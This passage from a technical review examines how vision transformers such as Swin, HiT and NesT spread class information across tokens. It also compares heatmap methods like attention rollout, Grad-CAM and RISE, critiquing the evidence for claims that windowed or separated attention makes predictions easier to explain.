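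*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) tests five models that use average pooling. It applies each model's own classifier to every cell of the model's final grid and checks whether at least one cell outside the object's box predicts the image's class. It then masks the object and repeats the test.

| Model | Type | Object visible | Object masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.5% | 28.7% |
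| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| Swin | Windowed attention | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | Window and grid attention | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In Swin, the share of images with such a cell fell by 53 percentage points when the object disappeared, compared with 6 in ResNet-50. Most of the class evidence in Swin's background therefore came from the object rather than the surrounding scene. This is further evidence against relying on Swin to keep tokens aligned with their positions. In the usual 224-pixel version, Swin's last stage has global attention, so information can reach the background just before pooling. The five models don't include a plain transformer, so the comparison can't show whether Swin spreads class information less than a plain transformer does.

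Swin's cells inside the box also predicted the class correctly more often, at 75.2%, compared with 58.3% for ConvNeXt and 33.7% for ResNet-50. That could reflect better alignment, but a model that predicted "elephant" in every cell would score 100% on elephant images. The box is also a rough outline and may include background. Swin's high score outside the box suggests that at least part of its high score inside comes from class information spreading across cells.

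Average pooling can still work better than a [CLS] token. In the LocAt experiment, it raised all three segmentation scores for the Tiny model but lowered all three for the Base model. An indiscriminate training signal may be better for the patch tokens than none, at least in a small model.

Shi and colleagues found much larger differences in their experiments with readouts. Their preferred readout applies a smoothing filter to every token, then averages each entry of the token vectors over only the tokens where the filter changes that entry least. They trained ViT-B/16 models on captioned images with several readouts, then segmented new images by matching each patch token to the category names, without training a segmentation classifier.

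| Readout | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | Segmentation, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 196 tokens | 55.3% | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Largest value of each entry | 53.1% | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| Average of the 98 most stable tokens | 56.2% | 75.9% | 18.0% |

Averaging half the tokens for each entry instead of all of them raised the PASCAL VOC score from 13.5% to 75.9% without reducing classification accuracy or restricting attention. Premise 1 is that global attention causes the loss of local content, but here the improvement came from changing the readout.

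The gain may overstate how much information the tokens had lost, because the test requires each token to match the text representation of its category directly. A trained classifier might have found the information in another form. The baselines also vary a lot. Elsewhere in the same paper, an unmodified CLIP model of the same size scored 49.0% on a version of PASCAL VOC with 20 categories, and the modified one scored 75.0%.

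*Beyond Classification* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why a model would put class information in the background, using a one-layer model with linear attention and average pooling. It assumes that object patches vary a lot while background patches are almost identical from image to image, and argues that training then easily leads the model to store global information in the background. Nearly constant backgrounds are plausible for medical scans, the paper's subject, but much less so for photographs. Shi and colleagues' readout relies on roughly the opposite assumption, that background tokens in photographs are more varied than object tokens. The one-layer model therefore only weakly supports a general explanation.

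### Selective attention without windows

Su tested whether tokens could become better aligned if they attended to fewer patches but could still choose them from the whole image. He replaced softmax with entmax-1.5, a function that gives weak matches a weight of exactly zero:

$$A_i=\left[\max\left(\frac{z_i-\tau}{2},\,0\right)\right]^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the attention score for patch $i$, and the threshold $\tau$ is set so that the weights add up to one. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Entmax gives about 0.83, 0.17, 0 and 0, so the two lowest-scoring patches contribute nothing, wherever they are in the image.

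Su trained small self-supervised transformers with each function for 200 epochs, froze them and trained linear segmentation classifiers on their patch tokens. Entmax raised the score from 42.80% to 48.78% on PASCAL VOC, from 19.85% to 21.97% on ADE20K and from 36.79% to 37.87% on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Registers raised the PASCAL VOC score but slightly lowered the other two. Processing [CLS] and patch tokens differently, as *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes, raised the PASCAL VOC score to 46.22% and the ADE20K score to 20.51%.

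Su argues that a token needs relevant context from elsewhere in the image and that windows would remove some of it. The results are consistent with that, but he trained no windowed version for comparison. They also come from one small model without repeated runs, so the one-point gain on Cityscapes may be chance. The six-point gain on PASCAL VOC is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that selective attention can improve spatial alignment without limiting how far a token can attend.

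## Explaining the predictions of Swin and other windowed models

Experiments have produced little evidence that windowed attention makes a trained model's predictions easier to explain. Methods that follow attention through a network have to be changed to work on Swin. Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, works on Swin without changes, but this is probably due more to Swin's average pooling than to its windows. When researchers apply the same method to Swin and to a plain vision transformer, neither model's explanations are consistently better.

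### The case for windows

A Swin token attends only within its window, so one can plot a head's attention weights over that small patch of the image and be sure that nothing outside it contributed in that step.

The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) scores 21 attention methods from 1 to 10 on efficiency, expressiveness and interpretability. Singh gives Swin the highest interpretability score, 8, because each window covers a contiguous region of the image and the shifts connect windows in a clear way.

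No interpretability experiment supports the score. Singh derives it from Swin's design and cites only the paper that introduced the model. A single rater assigned all the scores, with an assumed error of plus or minus one point, and several methods share Swin's score of 7. Swin is the only vision model on the list, so the survey doesn't rank it above a plain vision transformer. According to Singh, the interpretability scale mainly reflects which tools and theories exist for a method. That should lower Swin's score, because some of the main tools for plain transformers don't run on it.

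### How the heatmap methods work

Attention rollout estimates how much of each patch ends up in the [CLS] token, using only the attention weights. For each layer $l$, it averages the weights of all heads into one matrix $A_l$ and mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the skip connection. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers:

$$R_l=\tfrac{1}{2}(A_l+I)\,R_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

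The [CLS] row of the last $R$ is the heatmap. The patch shares in the four-patch example were a rollout for token 1. Rollout leaves out the value matrices and the MLPs. It also doesn't depend on the class, so it produces the same heatmap for "dog" and "cat" in a picture of both.

Grad-CAM starts from a late grid of features, usually the last one before the classifier. It calculates how much the class score would rise if feature $k$ became slightly stronger, and averages this over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$. The value of the heatmap at position $i$ is

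$$M_i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k x_{ik}\Big)$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the strength of feature $k$ at that position. Suppose the weights for "elephant" are 2 for a trunk feature and −1 for a grass feature. A position with a trunk strength of 3 and no grass gets 6. A position with a grass strength of 3 and no trunk gets −3, which becomes 0. Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Relevance propagation works backwards from the class score. At each layer, it divides an output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total relevance stays the same. For example, if two inputs contribute 8 and 2 to an output whose relevance is 5, they get relevances of 4 and 1.

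Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values and approximates the softmax with a linear function. A simpler method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps only the positive results and combines the layers much as rollout does. For example, a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 2 counts as 0.8, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −1 counts as 0. This heatmap depends on the class because the gradient does.

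RISE hides random parts of the image and gives each pixel the average class probability over the trials in which that pixel was visible. If the probability of "elephant" averages 0.8 when the head is visible and 0.4 when a piece of sky is visible, the head gets the higher value. RISE works the same way on any architecture because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but it needs thousands of trials, which makes it slow. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.67 seconds per image for RISE and 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

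### Adapting attention maps to Swin

Rollout doesn't carry over directly to Swin, for three reasons.

Swin has no [CLS] token, so attention rollout has no single row to read. Averaging the rows of all the final tokens is possible, but it loses much of the signal. In an image of a dog, a [CLS] token can attend mostly to the dog, and rollout shows this. Average pooling gives every final token the same weight, so rollout can show only how much the tokens drew on one another.

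Swin also computes a separate attention matrix for each window. In the first stage, this gives 64 small matrices per head, where a plain transformer has one large matrix. This is easy to fix by placing the small matrices in a large one and filling the rest with zeros.

Merging tokens is harder to handle because it shrinks the grid from 3,136 tokens to 784 after the first stage, so the matrices of the two stages can't be multiplied directly. Multiplying them requires deciding how much each of the four merged tokens contributed to the new one. An equal split is only a guess, because the network combines the tokens with a learned linear layer.

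Jia and colleagues omit rollout for Swin, arguing that windowed attention does not connect every pair of tokens. That is true of a single block but not of the whole network, since shifting the windows and merging patches eventually connect every part of the image.

Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, tried to adapt the attention-times-gradient method to Swin. They averaged the rows of merged tokens and replaced the [CLS] row with the sum of each token's contributions to all the final tokens. The method highlighted the object on a plain vision transformer, but on Swin it highlighted only the four corners of the image.

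They traced the problem to layer normalisation, which divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries before attention. If a token has very large entries, its attention weight therefore overstates how much of its original content it passes on, and Swin's corner tokens had unusually high variance. The correction divides each token's contribution by the token's standard deviation. If two tokens each contribute 0.2 and have standard deviations of 10 and 2, their corrected contributions are 0.02 and 0.1.

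The table shows how well the heatmaps outlined the object and what happened when the researchers removed pixels. A good heatmap scores high when the least important pixels are removed first and low when the most important are removed first.

| Model | Method | Overlap with object (mean IoU) | Least important first | Most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Attention times gradient | 39.1% | 57.1 | 43.2 |
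| Swin | Corrected | 49.4% | 62.1 | 37.8 |
| Swin | Corrected, with another layer | 54.2% | 66.9 | 36.0 |
| ViT | Attention times gradient | 58.3% | 54.6 | 17.3 |
| ViT | Corrected | 63.0% | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| ViT | Full relevance propagation | 62.0% | 54.2 | 17.0 |

The correction widened the gap between Swin's two removal scores from 14 points to 31, which was still smaller than the plain model's 38. The smaller gap doesn't prove that Swin's predictions are harder to trace, because the two models may react differently to missing pixels. The improvement shows that a method can work on a plain transformer and fail on Swin for a reason unrelated to windows. If the mean of a token's entries is close to zero, its standard deviation is proportional to its length, so the corner tokens may be a kind of outlier token.

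Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024), in *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, avoided the problem by changing the model. They build part of the explanation into the architecture by replacing every linear step with a "B-cos" step, whose output is

$$\|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|^B\,\text{sign}(\cos(x,w))$$

for an input $x$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 1. They used $B=2$ in their plain transformers. A cosine of 0.5 then counts as only 0.25, so a weight vector has to resemble its input closely to respond strongly. In training, this pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

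They applied this to both a plain transformer and Swin, using images of tissue and blood cells. They found it unclear how to visualise Swin's windowed attention, so they made a version with an ordinary global block at the end and visualised that block's attention. The maps from the standard Swin highlighted a few isolated spots, while those from the B-cos Swin covered nuclei and other parts of cells. Pathologists rated the B-cos Swin's maps as more plausible (p < 0.05).

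This rating compares two Swins, one with B-cos steps and one without, so it can't show that Swin is easier to explain than a plain transformer. The published maps also come from the global block, so they don't show windowed attention. Pathologists judged whether the maps highlighted medically meaningful structures, not whether the model relied on them. A third expert suggested that the plain transformer might be overfitting to patterns in the dataset, in which case an implausible map could accurately show what the model relied on.

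Windows were evidently unnecessary in the last block, since making it global did not reduce accuracy. The standard Swin's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 89.1% to 89.8% on the tissue images and from 48.2% to 49.1% on the blood cells, though these differences are small enough to be chance.

### Why Grad-CAM fits Swin

Grad-CAM is the usual choice for Swin because Swin ends with a grid of features, as convolutional networks do. Average pooling gives the result an exact meaning. As the earlier derivative showed, a change in any final token affects the score for class $c$ through the same factor, $w_c/N$, where $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights and $N$ is the number of tokens. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore the classifier's own weights divided by $N$, and the heatmap is

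$$M_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{w_c\cdot x_i}{N}\Big)$$

This is what token $i$ adds to the class score, with negative contributions set to zero. The result is exact if one takes the tokens after the final layer normalisation. In a [CLS] model, patch tokens influence the score only through attention, so Grad-CAM can only approximate their contributions.

Dividing the score among tokens, however, differs from dividing it among image regions. Karjauv's masking test found that much of the class evidence in Swin's background tokens came from the object, so Grad-CAM can correctly attribute part of the "elephant" score to a grass token even when the grass itself isn't evidence for that class.

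Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps were much more stable for Swin-B than for a plain ViT-B/16. They changed each image slightly and measured how much the heatmap changed. The average change was 0.20 for Swin and 1.94 for the plain model. With RISE, the plain model was slightly more stable, at 0.19 compared with 0.27 for Swin, so stability depends on the explanation method as well as the model.

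They credit windows for an even larger gap with Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher derivatives. It scored 0.21 on Swin and 17.2 on the plain model, where a few extreme images dominated the average. They say windows stop each position's derivatives from depending on the whole image. But no attention step comes after Swin's final grid, so windows can't affect how the class score depends on that grid. PVT-v2 also has no [CLS] token, and its attention covers the whole image, yet it was as stable as Swin with both methods (0.18 and 0.17). The way Swin reads out the class therefore explains the gap better than its windows do, though not completely, because two EfficientViT models without a [CLS] token had unstable Grad-CAM maps.

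### Wafer maps

Jia and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of Swin with a plain transformer, using the semiconductor wafer maps described earlier. They trained four models, three times each, to recognise nine classes. One Swin run failed to learn, so they replaced it with a run from a different random seed. They used rollout for the plain transformer (ViT-Tiny) and Grad-CAM for the other three models.

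The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. The first column averages the three training runs, and the others come from one run per model.

| Model and its usual method | Usual method | RISE | Random order | Usual method, blurred pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.480 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.475 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
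| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.508 | 0.681 |

Rollout on the plain transformer did far better than Grad-CAM on Swin. The result was consistent across training runs, and ViT-Tiny had the best score in eight of the nine classes. ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four models, so it may have scored well because a weaker classifier relies on fewer pixels. To check this, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on 140 images that all four models classified correctly. The scores barely changed, at 0.216 for ViT-Tiny and 0.452 for Swin.

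The first column compares pairs of a model and a method, so the difference could come from either the model or the method. When RISE is used for every model, the gap almost disappears, and ViT-Tiny scores 0.093 while Swin scores 0.096. Swin's predictions did depend on a small set of pixels, but Grad-CAM failed to find them. In the run used for the random-order test, its heatmap scored 0.440, hardly better than the 0.475 from removing pixels at random. On the insertion test, Grad-CAM was no better than random.

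Part of the reason is the size of Swin's final grid. The wafer maps are 64 by 64 pixels, and Swin reduces each side by a factor of 32, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid. Four numbers therefore determine the order in which the test removes 4,096 pixels. Suppose a defect covers 2% of the wafer and lies in the top left quarter. With a perfect heatmap, the test would remove the whole defect in the first 2% of pixels. A 2 by 2 map can at best rank the top left quarter first, and if the order within that quarter is effectively random, half of the defect remains after 12.5% of the pixels are removed. Rollout on ViT-Tiny had a 16 by 16 grid, and the masks for RISE had 8 by 8 cells, so both could be far more precise.

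The standard versions of the two convolutional networks also shrink images by a factor of 32, so the same limit probably applies to them. This would fit the heatmaps that Jia and colleagues describe. In the ResNet's heatmaps, nearly the same blob appeared in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect.

To check whether the advantage came from rollout or from the plain transformer, they also applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. It scored 0.492, no better than random order, although its grid was as fine as rollout's. They conclude that the advantage comes from using the model's own attention. But this control may be invalid. They took the features from the last transformer layer, and in a [CLS] model the patch tokens output by that layer don't affect the prediction. If Grad-CAM used those tokens, every gradient was zero and the map was blank, as it is in one of their ViT-Tiny examples. Nishankar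 and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the features just before the last attention step.

In a second, more convincing control, a heatmap made from only the last layer's [CLS] attention scored 0.367, compared with 0.211 for full rollout, so combining all the layers made a real difference. Part of rollout's lead over Grad-CAM on Swin may still come from the finer grid.

Swin drops to last place when the removed pixels are blurred instead of set to zero. Zero is a natural choice for these maps because it represents the area outside the wafer. Blurring fills a pixel from its neighbours and may leave a compact defect partly visible, which penalises a heatmap that has located the defect precisely. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found the same weakness when it compared nine kinds of replacement pixels on a ResNet-50 and a plain vision transformer. It concluded that the deletion test depends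 too heavily on this choice to be reliable for either model.

The experiment is a weak test of windowed attention. Jia and colleagues gave Swin windows of 4 by 4 tokens. The grids in its four stages are 16, 8, 4 and 2 tokens wide, so a single window covers the whole image from the third stage on. In a standard Swin-Tiny, this would make attention global in eight of the 12 blocks. The nearly equal RISE scores are therefore weak evidence about models that keep their windows separate for longer. The scores may also be close to the lowest possible, which would hide a small difference between the models.

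### Photographs

Rollout's lead on wafer maps doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared four methods on ImageNet by removing patches in both directions and subtracting one score from the other, so that higher is better. Rollout came last with 0.27, relevance propagation scored 0.34, and two methods that use gradients scored 0.37 and 0.38. On PASCAL VOC photographs that contain two classes, rollout scored 0.15 and relevance propagation scored 0.40. Rollout should do worst on such images because it ignores the class.

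On the industrial photographs that Jia and colleagues also used, Swin with Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.509, much better than the plain transformer's 0.770 with rollout (lower is better). With RISE, the plain transformer did better, scoring 0.656 to Swin's 0.709. With finer RISE masks and fewer images, Swin did better again, scoring 0.855 to the plain transformer's 0.989. The ranking changed with a setting of the explanation method that is not part of either model.

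Nishankar and colleagues compared many more methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of their tests, the faithfulness estimate, measures how well the importance a method assigns to pixels matches the drop in class score when those pixels are removed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows five of the 11 methods that ran on both models. Saliency uses the size of each pixel's gradient, occlusion slides a blank square across the image, and LIME hides random regions and fits a simple model to the results.

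| Method | Plain ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | −0.050 | 0.159 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | −0.045 |
| RISE | 0.089 | 0.027 |
| LIME | −0.051 | −0.248 |

Swin scored higher with seven of the eight methods that use gradients, and the plain transformer scored higher with all three that hide parts of the image. As in the wafer result, the method matters at least as much as the architecture. If windows made Swin's predictions more traceable, we would expect Swin to score higher with methods such as RISE, which depend only on how the output changes with the image.

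All the values are close to zero, though, so none of the heatmaps accurately predicted the effect of removing pixels. The differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also dropped the sign of every heatmap value, so a region that counts against the class looks as important as one that supports it. That could lower the scores of LIME and occlusion in particular. Their other test of faithfulness removed 224 random pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and its scores were mostly noise.

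They also measured whether heatmaps fell on the object. In Swin, the hottest pixel of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the box around the object in every image, compared with 93% of images for the plain transformer. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 60% of the time, because the boxes are large. When they used the object's exact outline and counted all the heat, Swin scored lower, with 51% of its heat on the object compared with 56% for the plain transformer. Each cell of Swin's 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so some heat will spill over the outline even if the right cells are hot.

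Better methods can still improve explanations of Swin's predictions. *Less is More* (2025) searches for a small set of image regions that is enough to support the prediction, and like RISE it needs no access to the model's layers. For a large plain transformer, it improved on RISE's deletion score by 49% and its insertion score by 20%. For a large Swin, the gains were 56% and 35%. These gains are relative, so they don't show which model ended up with the better explanations.

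## Models that keep image regions separate until late

A model with average pooling, such as Swin, lets us divide a class score exactly among its final tokens, but those tokens can contain information from all over the image. If each token stayed local, the same division would apply to regions of the image. Jeanneret and colleagues built the Hindered Transformer (HiT) to do this. Its patch tokens never exchange information through attention. The standard version of HiT is 8.6 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than a comparable plain transformer. NesT, an earlier design, attends within separate blocks of the image and matches Swin's accuracy, but it keeps the blocks separate only in its first few layers.

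### How HiT gets an exact sum

In HiT, the MLPs transform each patch token separately, and attention adds nothing to it from other patches. Only the [CLS] token attends to the patch tokens, and it skips the MLPs, so the network changes it only by adding to it.

Let $c^l$ be the [CLS] token after layer $l$, and $x_i^{l-1}$ the token for patch $i$ that enters that layer. With one attention head per layer,

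$$c^{l}=c^{l-1}+\sum_i a_i^{l}\,V^{l}x_i^{l-1}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the attention weight on patch $i$ and $V^l$ is the value matrix. Over all $L$ layers, the additions accumulate:

$$c^{L}=c^{0}+\sum_{l}\sum_i a_i^{l}\,V^{l}x_i^{l-1}$$

A linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$ for a class turns this into the class score:

$$s=(w\cdot c^{0}+b)+\sum_i\sum_{l} a_i^{l}\,(w\cdot V^{l}x_i^{l-1})$$

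The first bracketed part is the same for every image. The rest is a sum with one term for each patch in each layer. A patch's contribution to the score is the sum of its terms over the layers, and the contributions of all patches form the heatmap.

Using several heads only adds more terms to the sum. Layer normalisation before the classifier would also preserve the sum, because it subtracts an average, which we can do separately for each term, and divides every term by the same number.

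If patch tokens attended to one another, the formula would still hold, but $x_i$ would contain information from other patches, so its term would not belong to patch $i$ alone.

### Four patches through two layers

Suppose four patches show an elephant's head, its body, some grass and the sky. The table shows each attention weight multiplied by $w\cdot V^l x_i^{l-1}$, the amount the patch would add to the "elephant" score if it received all the attention in that layer.

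| Patch | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Body | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Grass | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Sky | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

If the constant part is 0.5, the score for "elephant" is 6.5. The head accounts for most of it, the grass lowers it slightly, and the sky contributes nothing.

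### What the sum leaves out

The patch tokens in HiT are independent of one another, but the attention weights in a layer add up to one, so more attention to one patch means less for the others.

Suppose we remove the sky and the [CLS] token's match with each remaining patch stays the same. The sky had a weight of 0.2 in both layers, so the other weights grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The score rises by 1.5 to 0.5 + 1.25 × 6.0 = 8.0, even though the sky's contribution was zero. Removing the head instead lowers the score by about 4.1, although its contribution was 5.0. In a real model, the matches in the second layer would change, because the [CLS] token would have gathered different information in the first.

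The sum therefore accounts exactly for the model's score, but it doesn't predict how removing a patch changes that score. Insertion and deletion tests measure such changes, so even an exact heatmap can do poorly on them.

One patch can also affect how much credit another receives. After the first layer, the [CLS] token may contain evidence of an elephant's head, which can make it attend more to the grass in the second layer. If the grass patch favours "elephant", its contribution then grows because of the head. This influence is much more limited than in an ordinary transformer, where the grass token could come to contain a description of the elephant itself.

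Another limit, which Jeanneret and colleagues note, is that the map shows where the evidence is but not which feature provides it. A contribution of 5.0 from the head patch could come from the trunk, the ear or the texture of the skin. HiT is designed to make contributions traceable, and their exact sum doesn't make the model's mechanisms any easier to understand.

### How well HiT's heatmaps do

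Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT's own heatmaps on ImageNet with those from two standard methods, Grad-CAM and rollout, applied to the same model. HiT's heatmaps had an insertion score of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for rollout (higher is better).

Because the model is the same each time, the differences must come from the heatmaps. In the example, rollout would give the sky as much credit as the body in the second layer, since both have an attention weight of 0.2. HiT's map also accounts for what each patch passes on and how that relates to the class, which seems to matter a good deal.

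The comparison doesn't show that HiT's predictions are easier to trace than a plain transformer's. Testing that would require applying a method that works on any model, such as RISE, to both. When Jia and colleagues did this with Swin and a plain transformer on wafer maps, a large gap between them almost disappeared.

### What the separation costs

HiT-B, the Base version, classifies 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly. DeiT3-B, a plain vision transformer of the same size class, reaches 83.6%.

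Even the 75.0% depends on some mixing, because the standard HiT-B averages neighbouring patch tokens at layers 4 and 8. The MLPs that follow process each average as a whole, so each of their terms belongs to a group of patches and we can't divide it exactly among them. Two rounds of averaging over squares of 2 by 2 tokens, for instance, would put 16 patches in one group. The sum over groups is still exact, but the heatmap becomes coarser.

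Without pooling, every term in HiT-B belongs to a single patch, and the model reaches 71.5% accuracy, 12.1 points below DeiT3-B. Average pooling recovers 3.5 of those points. In a small version of HiT, convolutional pooling raised accuracy by about ten points, though some of that gain may come from the convolution's extra learned weights. Convolutional pooling also entangles the patches, because a convolution uses tokens from neighbouring groups as well.

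Much of the accuracy gained from mixing therefore seems to come from exchange between neighbours, as the fur-or-carpet example would suggest. But the gap between HiT and DeiT3-B reflects more than the loss of attention between patches, because HiT also removes the MLPs from the [CLS] token.

The 71.5% accuracy is also surprisingly high for a model whose patch tokens never interact. Most ImageNet images evidently contain enough information in separate patches for a weighted sum to give the right class. Accuracy would probably drop more on tasks that depend on how parts are arranged.

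### An exact sum over mixed tokens

*SAP-ViT*, the 2026 proposal for medical images, keeps ordinary global attention but makes the readout additive. A small MLP gives each final patch token $e_i$ a score, softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and the class score is

$$\ell_c=b_c+\sum_i \alpha_i\,(w_c\cdot e_i)$$

This is as exact as HiT's sum, but each $e_i$ has passed through every attention layer, so its term can depend on the whole image. The [CLS] token is also present in those layers and can pass global information back to the patches.

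Even with its additive readout, the model was more accurate than a plain transformer with the same configuration on all four medical datasets. For example, it scored 99.3% against 97.3% on brain scans and 87.8% against 78.0% on breast ultrasound images. HiT's lower accuracy on ImageNet therefore probably comes from keeping the patches apart rather than from requiring an additive score, although the medical datasets are small and very different from ImageNet.

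To link the mixed tokens to places in the image, the researchers train a second network after the classifier. It takes a patch's embedding before the first layer and its token after the last, and estimates what context the layers added. The method then highlights the input patches that most resemble this estimate. But part of the training objective rewards estimates that resemble the token's own input patch. This pulls the map towards the token's own position, or towards similar-looking patches, when the aim is to find information from elsewhere. The researchers describe the result as an approximate association rather than a causal attribution.

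The researchers scored heatmaps by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. SAP-ViT averaged 0.216 over the four datasets, compared with 0.143 for LIME, 0.132 for rollout and 0.131 for Grad-CAM. Its lead comes entirely from insertion, since on every dataset at least one other method had a better deletion score. The comparison also varies both the model and the explanation method, because the researchers applied LIME, rollout and Grad-CAM to the plain transformer.

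When the model is trained without the penalty that concentrates the weights on a few tokens, its class score is still an exact sum of contributions, but its heatmap score on brain scans falls from 0.333 to −0.060. Exactness alone evidently doesn't produce a good heatmap. The heatmap also doesn't use the exact contributions, but starts from the tokens with the largest $\alpha_i$, which are the same for every class.

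*SAP-ViT* discusses HiT but does not test it, so we don't know whether HiT's stricter separation would produce better maps on the same scans.

Even less is certain in models without an additive readout, because a patch's score isn't its contribution to the prediction. Nothing in their design prevents the background from outscoring the object. When Schaffer and colleagues applied classifiers to single patch tokens, the object outscored the background in 92.2% of images for DeiT-B but in only 1.4% for DeiT-S, a smaller model from the same family. In the second-to-last layer of one DINOv2 model, the background tended to outscore the object in images of animals, while images of other objects showed no clear preference. HiT can also give the background a high contribution, but the evidence in that contribution must come from the background patch itself, although other patches can influence its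 weight.

### NesT's blocks and tree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed NesT in *Nested Hierarchical Transformer*, mainly to simplify windowed attention and to learn from less data. They also claimed interpretability as a benefit.

NesT cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, giving a grid of 56 by 56 tokens. It divides this grid into 16 blocks of 14 by 14 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. Ordinary transformer layers process each block separately, without shifting the block borders as Swin does. The network then halves the grid in each direction, so every four neighbouring blocks become one block of 14 by 14 tokens. More layers process the resulting four blocks, and a second merge leaves a single block for the whole image. After further layers, global average pooling produces the vector for the classifier.

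The blocks form a tree, with the whole image at the root, its four quarters below it, and the 16 small blocks as leaves. Zhang's (2022) blog post *Nested Hierarchical Transformer*, which shares the paper's title, describes each node as containing independent information about its block.

NesT keeps image regions fully separate only in the leaves. When it merges blocks, it applies a 3 by 3 convolution and then takes the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Both steps run on the whole grid, so they cross block borders. A token at the edge of a block can pick up information from a neighbouring token that has already attended to all of its own block. The next attention layer then spreads this information through the new block. As a result, the tokens in the top left quarter can draw on nine of the 16 leaves instead of four.

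Zhang and colleagues deliberately merged across the borders between groups of four blocks, because they found that merging on the whole grid was important for accuracy. Like HiT's convolutional pooling, this improved accuracy but also mixed the regions.

NesT also stops separating the regions early. Its smallest version has two layers in the 16 blocks, two in the four quarters and eight in the single block that covers the whole image. Attention is therefore global from the fifth of its 12 layers, while a Swin-T token can't draw on the whole image until the seventh transformer block. In the two larger versions, 20 of the 24 layers are global. The paper's configuration table pairs the layer counts with the levels in the opposite order, but only the order given here fits the amount of computation the paper reports.

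### Following the tree to an explanation

The explanation method, GradCAT, starts at the root and repeatedly chooses the most important of four regions. For the map of features $\alpha$ at one level, it multiplies each entry by the derivative of the class score $Y_c$ with respect to that entry:

$$h=\alpha\cdot\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial \alpha}$$

It averages $h$ over each quarter of the map, selects the quarter with the highest average and repeats the calculation for that part of the level below. The algorithm printed in the paper has a minus sign before the derivative, which would select the region that most lowers the score. This must be a mistake or a different sign convention, because higher values mean greater importance according to the text.

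Suppose the averages for the four quarters are 0.1 (top left), 0.6 (top right), 0.2 (bottom left) and 0.3 (bottom right). GradCAT selects the top right quarter. If the averages inside it are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in the same order, it then selects the bottom left part. These two choices narrow the image to one block of 56 by 56 pixels.

The method chooses a quarter before comparing the blocks inside it, so it can miss the best block. For example, if one quarter contains a block with a value of 1.6 and three with a value of zero, and another contains four blocks with values of 0.5 each, the averages are 0.4 and 0.5. The search goes to the second quarter and misses the strongest block. A single path also can't show evidence spread over several places. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less meaningful for large, centred objects, which they say appear in most ImageNet images.

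The evidence for GradCAT consists of example images. In a picture with two dogs and two cats, the paths for the four highest-scoring classes led to the matching animals. In a picture labelled "lighter", the labelled object was a matchstick at the bottom right, but the path led to a red light at the top left. Zhang interprets this as a correct prediction based on a mistaken cue. One could check this by covering the red light and seeing whether the prediction changes, but neither the paper nor the post reports such a test.

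Zhang and colleagues measured how well class activation maps locate objects. These maps show how much each final token contributes to the class score before average pooling. NesT's maps located objects better than rollout on DeiT and Grad-CAM++ on a ResNet-50. This tests how well the maps overlap with the objects rather than what the model relied on. The researchers also chose the best threshold for each method on the same images they used for the comparison.

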